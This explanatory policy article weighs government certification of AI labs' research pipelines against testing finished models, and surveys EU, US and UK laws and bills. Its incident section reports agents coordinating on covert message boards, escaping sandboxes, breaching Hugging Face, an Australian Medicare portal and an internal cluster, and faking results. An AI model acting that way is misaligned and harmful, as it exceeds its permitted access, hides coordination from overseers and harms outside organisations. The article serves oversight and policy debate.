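# Government certification of AI developers' research pipelines

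## What would be certified, and why look inside the lab?

Government certification of AI developers' research pipelines is a proposed form of regulation. An agency would inspect and test the internal systems that leading AI companies use to train models and run AI agents, which are model-based programs that carry out long tasks with little human help. Companies whose systems met a standard would receive a certificate. As of December 2026, no government appears to run such an agency. Federal oversight in the United States relies on voluntary model testing and a voluntary accord that six technology chiefs signed in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

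Certification would apply to frontier developers, or labs, which are firms that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Each law defines this group by its own thresholds, but the group is small. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put it at five to ten firms in the United States. The agency would certify a lab's research pipeline, meaning the people, code, computing clusters, training runs, test environments and AI agents that produce its next model. It would examine the pipeline's security, which is its protection against theft, sabotage and intrusion, whether by outsiders, staff or AI agents. It would also examine oversight, which is how the lab sees, limits and stops what its own AI systems do.

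### Inside a research pipeline

A pipeline begins with code and data. Researchers write the training software, gather the text and other material from which a model will learn, and record which methods worked. These methods are valuable in themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a foreign adversary that steals an algorithmic secret and uses it to build powerful models without copying any of the lab's own. A saboteur who slips malicious material into the training data can also make the finished model malfunction whenever a chosen trigger appears.

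During the training run, which comes next, a cluster of specialised chips adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model predicts its training material well. In a further phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and grading software rewards the attempts that succeed. The weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's filters. Copies accumulate on the training cluster, in the storage where the lab saves intermediate versions, and on the machines that serve the model to testers, staff and customers. A thief needs only one copy, and could be an outsider with a stolen password, an employee, or an AI agent that has gained an administrator's rights.

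Reinforcement learning also involves agents acting on real computers long before anyone outside the lab uses the model, because a model that practises programming has to run programs. Labs confine this activity to sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often have no internet access, but the isolation is rarely complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's sandboxes could reach one shared internal service, from which agents installed software packages, and that this service could reach the internet to fetch them. An agent that finds a flaw in such a service can reach systems it isn't permitted to access.

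Test environments use the same kind of sandbox, but labs often test models without the public version's safeguards to measure what they can do at their most dangerous. In a cybersecurity evaluation, the model's task is to break into a machine. A lab's strongest model may therefore be attacking computers with its safeguards off, while the sandbox keeps the attack from reaching other people's systems. Sometimes another company builds the sandbox, because labs also run evaluations on outside vendors' systems.

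Labs also use models inside the company, often for research, before or without public release. This is called internal deployment. Staff give agents accounts, credentials and access to the code base. The agents write training software, run experiments and check the work of other models, and their output goes into the next training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a model with goals its developer did not intend could help build its successors or oversee the lab's cyber defences. A fault in such a model would also affect those successors or the lab's security.

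Most of the evidence on how much of the research AI agents already do comes from the labs themselves. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That share doesn't show who chose the experiments. In September Anthropic added that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time, under human direction. There is little doubt that agents are doing more of the work, and AP also describes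 frontier models that write their developers' internal code.

### Audit, inspection, certificate, licence, supervision

Proposals for checking labs use these words loosely, and they describe quite different powers.

An audit is a structured check of an organisation's claims or practices against stated criteria, by its own staff or by outsiders. An accountant's yearly review of a charity's books is an audit. In an inspection, officials have the legal power to enter premises or systems, see records and question staff, as a food inspector can enter a restaurant kitchen without the owner's consent. Certification is a formal finding, valid for a stated scope and time, that an organisation meets a standard. A farmer without organic certification, for example, can still grow carrots but may not sell them as organic.

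A licence is legal permission that someone must have before doing something, such as driving a car. A certificate becomes a licence when the law forbids operating without it. Under continuous supervision, a standing team follows one company closely and may ask for any relevant information at any time. Regulators supervise large banks this way.

A scheme for certifying pipelines combines at least two of these, since the agency inspects and then certifies. Making the certificate a licence as well is a separate choice, and by far the most consequential one, because a lab that failed would then have to stop work. In a hypothetical case, the agency might certify that on 1 March a lab's two training clusters, its cyber test environments and its internal coding agents met the standard, with the finding lapsing after twelve months. The certificate would not mean that any of the lab's models was safe.

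### The incidents of 2026

In July and August 2026, at least three labs (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) disclosed that their models had broken into real-world systems during the labs' internal work, before or apart from any public release.

The largest case grew out of reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI began in May and June on several research models it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent in training left a note for other agents in the shared package service on 12 May, and on 26 May an agent used that service to reach the open internet. Agents that were supposed to work alone kept using the service as a message board, and on 4 July their traffic took the service down. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had another message board and another way to reach the open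 internet.

The evaluation, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck searched for solutions elsewhere, and from 11 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites OpenAI's technical report. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator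 access to an OpenAI research cluster and could read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its own security monitoring tool.

The model behind most of this was never a product. CyberScoop reported that only a small number of OpenAI staff used it, for internal research. One team at the company noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which it ran on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

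Most of these numbers come from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The public has to rely on OpenAI's account of the weeks in May and June when the behaviour took hold.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems, across three organisations. The earliest dated from April. In four runs, the model attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target, and reached a database with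 several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the remaining run, a model scanned some 9,000 targets before it compromised one, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that this was an internal model that Anthropic did not intend for general release.

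The cause was much more mundane than at OpenAI. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside evaluation partner. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their fit with what their developer intends. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by then had noticed nothing.

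In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, not doing a hacking exercise. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 19 June Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, describes an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), OpenAI found the intrusion on 11 August while reviewing the activity of models in training. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office heard of it nine days later. The agent had copied unpublished statistics and internal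 files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its review found no evidence of access to patient records, and the suggestion that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Medicare was one of at least four Australian government sites involved.

Axios reported that Meta, too, said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real-world systems during testing before release. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Nobody outside the labs knows how many runs there were, so outsiders can't calculate a rate from these known cases.

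The incidents are good evidence that agents can harm outsiders from inside a pipeline, but much weaker evidence about the theft of model weights, the other half of what a certificate would cover. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the company's cases, and OpenAI reports that the agents took credentials, code and evaluation data. The incidents are indirectly relevant to weight theft because an agent with administrator rights on a research cluster is much closer to the weights than its developer intended, and OpenAI tightened access to its weights afterwards.

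### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan published their paper with the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, in July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face break-in. They distinguish between laws that regulate models, uses of AI, and companies, or entities, and they want frontier AI to be regulated mainly through laws of the third kind. They discuss both whom such a law should cover and what it should require.

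On coverage, their main example is SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) to train, and a later amendment added a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. That same month OpenAI released o1, whose gains came from reinforcement learning and the time it spent on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Counting the operations is also difficult. A regulator would have to decide whether to include the computing used to generate artificial training data and the failed runs that a lab restarts. It would also have to decide whether the law covers a cheaper model, trained below the threshold, that uses a better design discovered by a covered model. A regulator could settle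 each of these questions, but it would have to keep revisiting them as methods changed, and labs could design around each answer.

They propose a threshold based on the company's spending instead. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research towards general-purpose AI, a figure they offer only as an illustration. The obvious way to evade the threshold is to split the spending among subsidiaries. They answer that corporate, labour and banking law already have ways to deal with such arrangements, and that evasion would be hard to hide with so few firms at the frontier. This seems right for the few labs there now.

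The part of the paper about what a law should demand is more directly relevant to certification. Some dangers have little to do with the properties of any one model, such as a badly guarded algorithmic secret, an employee who sabotages a safety-critical system, or a board that quietly abolishes an internal check. Others arise from combinations of models. The paper asks whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computing to train. The July swarm comes close to answering this, since examining a single agent on a single ExploitGym task would have revealed little about what 1,200 of them could do with a shared message board.

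Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with medicines. A drug does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does after producing it, so regulators can examine the product. A bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank. They consider frontier AI more like banking, because a lab keeps changing, running and guarding its models after release. The comparison holds for a model that the lab runs on its own computers. It is weaker for a model whose weights the lab has published, because the lab no longer controls the copies that others have downloaded.

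The authors describe a range of possible duties, from public disclosure up to rules like those for nuclear power plants, with site licences, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff. They do not choose among these options or endorse a certification agency, and they say they may disagree with each other about the choice.

In a 2026 essay written after the Hugging Face attack, Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, also argues for oversight inside the lab, but his reason is timing. He thinks many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up a training run or a reinforcement learning environment, so government may need to step in long before deployment. He notes that about a week after the public began to use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, the company revealed that it was already using a stronger model internally for mathematics. A government that learns about models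 only when they are released is at least one model behind. Leicht would have embedded private evaluators do the oversight instead of officials, because he thinks the US government lacks the talent and that civil servants inside private companies would be too intrusive.

### Testing the finished model instead

Under the rival approach, the government, or someone it trusts, would test each model before the lab releases it, but would not inspect the lab's internal workings.

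Testing the finished model at release has several advantages. A finished model is fixed, so a second team can repeat the test and compare results, which nobody can do with last month's state of a computing cluster. The testers need access to the model and little else, so they have no reason to read staff messages, and no government office ends up holding every lab's trade secrets. Release is also when the number of people who can reach a model may go from a few hundred to hundreds of millions, and when criminals among them can begin to misuse it. If officials with the right skills are scarce, it is sensible to assign them to this testing.

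The labs' own findings partly support this view. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour it found. OpenAI found that a model's rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. On this reading, the problem was never in the released product, and labs could fix it by applying the same safeguards in-house, without an inspectorate.

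But the same finding counts against relying on release tests. If the wrapping around a model changes its behaviour a hundredfold, a test of the wrapped product measures the lab's safest configuration. The product could pass while the same lab's bare model was at work inside Hugging Face. A model that the lab never means to release would not be tested at all, and at least two of the models in these incidents were never meant for release. Exposure did not depend on release either, since Hugging Face, the three organisations in Anthropic's report and the Australian government were not customers trying out a new product. In the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases the harm arose from capability testing itself, so a law that required more testing without checking where labs do it could add to the risk it was meant to reduce.

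A defender of model testing could propose requiring the test before a lab first uses a model internally. That would catch some of what a release test misses, but it would still come too late for the OpenAI case, where the first stray message appeared in the middle of a training run, before there was a finished model to submit. Requiring tests at intervals during training would close that gap, but it would put testers inside the pipeline, and the approach would lose much of its simplicity. Some lawmakers have moved in this direction. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted rules on containment in that federal bill after the Hugging Face attack. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reported that Australia's planned regulator would oversee safety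 controls during development as well as deployment.

Inspectors might have caught some of the failures behind these incidents, but probably not all. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about, so an inspector who came in April would probably have passed it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The other failures were ordinary: existing monitoring software did not run on the riskiest evaluations, the people leading the later response did not understand the warnings that staff had seen, and a test range that everyone believed to be offline had a live internet connection. An inspector with a checklist and the right to see the configuration could have found the monitoring gap and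 the open connection in a routine visit, provided that the inspection covered the lab's vendors, because the open connection at Anthropic ran through Irregular's environment.

Inspecting companies also leaves a gap that model testing can partly fill. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a law aimed at the largest spenders will miss dangerous capabilities if they spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this problem. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have capabilities comparable to those of its July agents. A developer below the spending threshold would never be inspected, so a test before it publishes the weights may be the only official check on its model.

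## What may governments inspect today, and what would pending bills add?

None of the frontier AI laws or agreements in force in the European Union, the United States or Britain lets officials enter a lab, examine its research pipeline and certify the result. The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents and test models, but mainly once a model is on the market. American states collect reports from labs, and Illinois will add yearly audits by private firms from 2028. Federal testing in the United States and government testing in Britain depend on the labs' consent.

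Some American proposals go much further. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from July, would give private auditors access to a lab's staff and systems, and would cover internal deployment. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy proposal, would have federal examiners work inside the labs while models are being built. Neither plan includes a certificate for the lab.

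| Instrument and status | Who may look | At what | Compulsion | Anything certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission, or experts it appoints | Documents, models and source code; mostly not research before a model is marketed | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| California SB 53 (in force) | State emergency office; attorney general enforces | Company reports, including summaries of risk from internal use | Fines up to $1 million per violation | No |
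| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Company frameworks and incident reports | Fines | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (adopted; audits from 2028) | Independent auditors | Frontier developers, every year | Audit mandatory | No |
| California SB 813 (2025 bill text) | Private bodies that the attorney general designates | Models whose developers apply | None; a certificate helps in court | Yes, a model or application |
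| California AB 1405 (2025 bill text) | State agency | AI auditors, not labs | Auditors must enrol | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | Federal agencies | Models with strong hacking ability, shortly before release | None | No |
| CAISI agreements (in force) | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models, before and after release | None | No |
| UK AI Security Institute (operating) | Institute staff | Whatever a lab agrees to share | None | No |
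| White House accord (September 2026) | Internal and external auditors | Safety at the companies that signed | None | No |
| Great American AI Act (June discussion draft) | Third-party auditors | Frontier developers | Audit mandatory | No |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced July; under revision) | Private auditors and federally licensed assessors | Staff, records and systems, including internal use; the revision adds AI that builds AI | Fines up to $1 million a day; emergency orders | No, but assessors sign an opinion |
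| American AI Security Act (introduced November) | National Security Agency | Models before release, with information on their training | Release generally waits for the review | No, but close to a licence for each release |
| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced July) | Homeland Security Department | Incidents in systems offered to third parties | Fines up to $20 million a day | No |
| National AI Charter Act (framework only) | Federal inspectors and certified non-profits | High-risk systems before release and in use; company conduct | No charter, no business | Yes, a charter that works as a licence |
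| Embedded examiners (framework only) | Federal examiners | Facilities and models during development | Full access | No |

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this class if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law and in the FRONTIER Act. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, a duty that covers the pipeline as well as the product.

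The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Under Article 91 it can demand a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can get access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93 the Commission can then require the developer to fix a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access risks the fine shown in the table. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

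This comes closer to inspection than anything else in force, but Articles 91 to 93 contain no right to enter premises or question staff. The Act's scope is a bigger obstacle, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market. The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was never a product, so it would probably fall outside most of these rules. The Commission might still reach the cluster where it ran indirectly, if the cluster also held the weights of a model on sale in Europe, because the security duty for that model would apply there.

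Under the Act, accredited bodies issue certificates for some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric systems. There is no equivalent for general-purpose models. Their developers can follow an official code of practice to help show compliance, but they don't receive a certificate for doing so.

### State reports and private audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

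SB 53 therefore covers internal deployment, but only through documents that the company writes. It gives state officials no right to test a model, read a log or visit a cluster. At OpenAI, monitoring software was switched off for the riskiest evaluations. A lab where this happened could still report in good faith that it closely monitored its internal agents, and the official who read the summary would have no way to find out. The law bans false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers, but these provisions help only if someone inside the company notices the problem and speaks up.

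*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, defends starting this way because AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting leaves the public exposed. Under SB 53, companies design their own safeguards and disclose how they work, and government bodies check the claims, which is meant to produce evidence for later laws. The study says California still lacks, among other things, enough capacity for evaluation and an answer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the research that produces their successors. One of the study's writers has since moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the project, is now at OpenAI. The case for gathering evidence first was stronger before the summer of 2026, because the incidents have since supplied a fair amount of evidence, most of it from the labs' own searches of their records.

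The California law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers. That department already supervises banks, so New York may be the first state to apply bank supervision practices to AI labs, although the office's work begins with the companies' own filings.

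Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Private auditors will carry them out starting in 2028. Labs in the United States will therefore not face a compulsory outside check for more than a year, unless Congress acts sooner or replaces the state rule with its own.

Two other California measures bear on certification. In its 2025 text, SB 813 came closer to providing for a certificate than any other instrument in the table except Jayapal's charter. The attorney general would designate private bodies that could certify a developer's model or application against standards for preventing injury and property damage. Applying would be voluntary, and certification would give the developer a defence in court if someone later sued over harm from the certified model. The certificate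 would cover only the model or application, so a lab could hold one without anyone having examined its research cluster. AB 1405, also in its 2025 text, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits required by state law, and would let the public report auditors' misconduct.

### Testing by consent

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, invites developers to show the government their strongest models before release. As Mondaq explains, agencies are to write classified benchmarks for hacking ability, and a model that meets them counts as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release. The order rules out any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

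Earlier drafts allowed 90 days. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that industry figures and advisers to the president lobbied against those drafts, and that the final version gives companies significant influence over which models it covers. David Sacks, one of those advisers, said the order was intended only for models that mark a clear step up in cyber capability, not for each new version. Agencies that get access must protect the lab's secrets, including from their own insiders. A compulsory inspection body would need the same rules.

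Thirty days before release is late to inspect a research pipeline. A government tester under this order would not have seen the models behind OpenAI's escapes in May, because the company did not plan to release them.

Much of the federal expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that grew out of the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. A lab that declined to cooperate would break no law. The centre's own position is also fragile, because Congress has never formally authorised it (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*).

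Britain's AI Security Institute, a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also relies on labs' consent. It is not a regulator, and it tests models and safeguards that labs choose to share. This arrangement can sometimes give testers more access than a statute would, because a lab that trusts them may provide a version of a model with its safeguards switched off. But the lab still chooses which model is tested and when, and it can stop cooperating if the findings become awkward.

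AP reports that in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety auditors, and leaves open the possibility of regulation. An outside auditor could in principle examine a training cluster as well as a finished model, but without a legal right of access would see only what the company agreed to show. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, an advocacy and research group, wants the law to require audits of every frontier developer.

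### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), began as part of a much larger proposal. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 270 pages. According to FedScoop, it would have put CAISI into law with $100 million a year for three years. It also covered topics from workforce surveys to international standards, and its frontier provisions included incident reports and third-party audits. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, announced the separate bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

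The FRONTIER Act combines a threshold for models with thresholds for companies. Any company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model is a frontier developer. It becomes "large" if, over three years, it earns more than $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. That is about a third of the yearly spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan used as an illustration. It becomes "very large" if it earns more than $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion. Each category adds duties to those of the category below it.

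A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. This official could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If a new method gave dangerous capabilities to models trained with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model they release. They would also have to tell the Under Secretary about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had happened. Such incidents include theft of weights and loss of control of a model. Each incident report would have to state whether the incident arose from internal use.

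The bill doesn't define loss of control, so when the 72 hours begin would depend on how officials interpret the term. Some OpenAI staff noticed agents on the open internet in late May. If escaping a sandbox counts, the 72 hours could have begun then, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If only serious damage by a model counts, the company could have waited until July.

Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk that meets federal minimum requirements. The framework would have to describe how the developer decides whether to use a model internally and how it protects unreleased weights. Every three months, or on another schedule that the Under Secretary accepts, the developer would send a summary of the risks from internal use. This reporting requirement closely follows California's, except that in California the developer sets the alternative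 schedule itself.

Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the lab had followed its framework. The auditor would have access to all materials, records, staff and systems reasonably required for the audit. The lab could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking and copying. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

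These rights would give an outsider legal access to much of the pipeline for the first time, but mainly to compare it with the lab's own promises. The required security section covers weights but not algorithmic secrets, which Ball and Ramakrishnan considered worth stealing in themselves. The text is also unclear about what officials would see afterwards. One clause requires the lab to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, while another grants access to the audit report only in redacted form.

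The very large developers would face a stricter check. Each would hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor with a federal licence, to judge whether its safeguards were adequate as well as whether it had followed its own rules. The bill explicitly applies this check to internal use. The assessor could request unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to report any material limit on that access.

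At least every six months, the assessor would send a report to the lab and the Under Secretary at the same time, with any weaknesses and recommended fixes. The lab would have 14 days to describe its response, and the assessor another seven to state whether that response was adequate. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident. The first assessment could easily come eighteen months after enactment, because Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and a lab would have a year to hire an assessor after the first suitable licence is issued.

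The bill has few provisions for a lab that ignores a bad report. The $1 million daily fines apply to a lab that fails to hire an assessor, blocks access, misses a report or misrepresents the facts, but not directly to one that declines to make a recommended fix. Regulations under the bill could make some fixes compulsory, and a lab that broke its own framework could be fined under the separate audit rules. Otherwise, ignoring a report has serious consequences only if there is an imminent catastrophic risk, which the assessor must refer to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

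The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. Renewal would require a new finding, and federal courts could review the orders. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. The power to suspend or restrict is the only one in the FRONTIER Act that would let the government itself stop work inside a pipeline.

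The registration rule is the provision closest in legal form to a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current filing and a paid fee. The filing contains little more than names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the bill sets no safety test for it. But Congress could turn registration into a licence by also requiring a certificate that the pipeline met a standard. As the bill stands, the federal government would license the assessor, not the lab. The assessor's signed report covers a stated scope and period, much as a certificate would, but does not include a pass or fail result for the lab.

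Trahan has since been reworking the bill. Politico reported that the new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those audits would cover the part of the pipeline where agents write training software and run experiments. Trahan's summary of 19 November also includes an Office of AI Security. A week later, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that no bill text had followed and that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

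The revision also reverses course on state law. The June draft would have blocked state rules on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the draft. The July bill would bar states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Under the November summary, states could keep stricter rules and would lose only weaker ones. A federal ceiling on state rules would stop any state from setting up a tougher inspectorate than the federal one, including a state that wanted to try certification first.

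### Bills that stop at release

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), rather than private auditors, access to covered models before first release and again before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information on training, safety tests and deployment plans.

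The agency would look for serious cyber capabilities and for help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

A lab would take this review seriously because it is nearly a licence for each release. The NSA would also learn something about how the lab trained the model. But like any release test, the review would miss models that the lab used only for its own research.

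The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap, even though Representative Ted Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach met neither condition, so the bill would not have covered it.

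Other plans are less specific about inspection. Two separate proposals are called the SAFE AI Act. Senator Mark Warner's would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, lead a process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the other in November. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision.

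In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Her framework would also require developers to report loss of control over autonomous agents and unsafe recursive self-improvement. These reports would disclose some of what happens inside the research pipeline, but requiring them would not give the government a right to inspect it.

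### Charters and resident examiners

The National AI Charter Act proposed by Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would regulate AI companies before any of their models. Jayapal released it on 1 October as a framework, and it has no bill text. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Charters would need renewal every ten years.

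Companies would have to show in isolated government test facilities that their high-risk systems are safe, and get federal approval before releasing them. They would also keep emergency shutdown systems that federal safety inspectors could trigger by direct order. Every quarter, executives would sign statements on safety and compliance under penalty of perjury.

The framework has a licence, inspectors and signed certifications, so on paper it has more of the parts of a certification scheme than any other plan here. But much of what a charter would depend on is unrelated to the security of a cluster or the monitoring of agents. Companies would have to separate AI infrastructure from AI systems, stay out of search and social media, and give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate. A lab could therefore lose its charter over its ownership structure even if nothing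 was wrong with its pipeline. A ten-year term is also very long for a finding about systems that change every week. The framework doesn't yet define an "AI company".

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* is narrower and deals more directly with the research pipeline. It would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies publish a common scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Teams of federal examiners would then work inside companies developing the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. They would test whether safeguards matched the risk and protected the model from theft and misuse.

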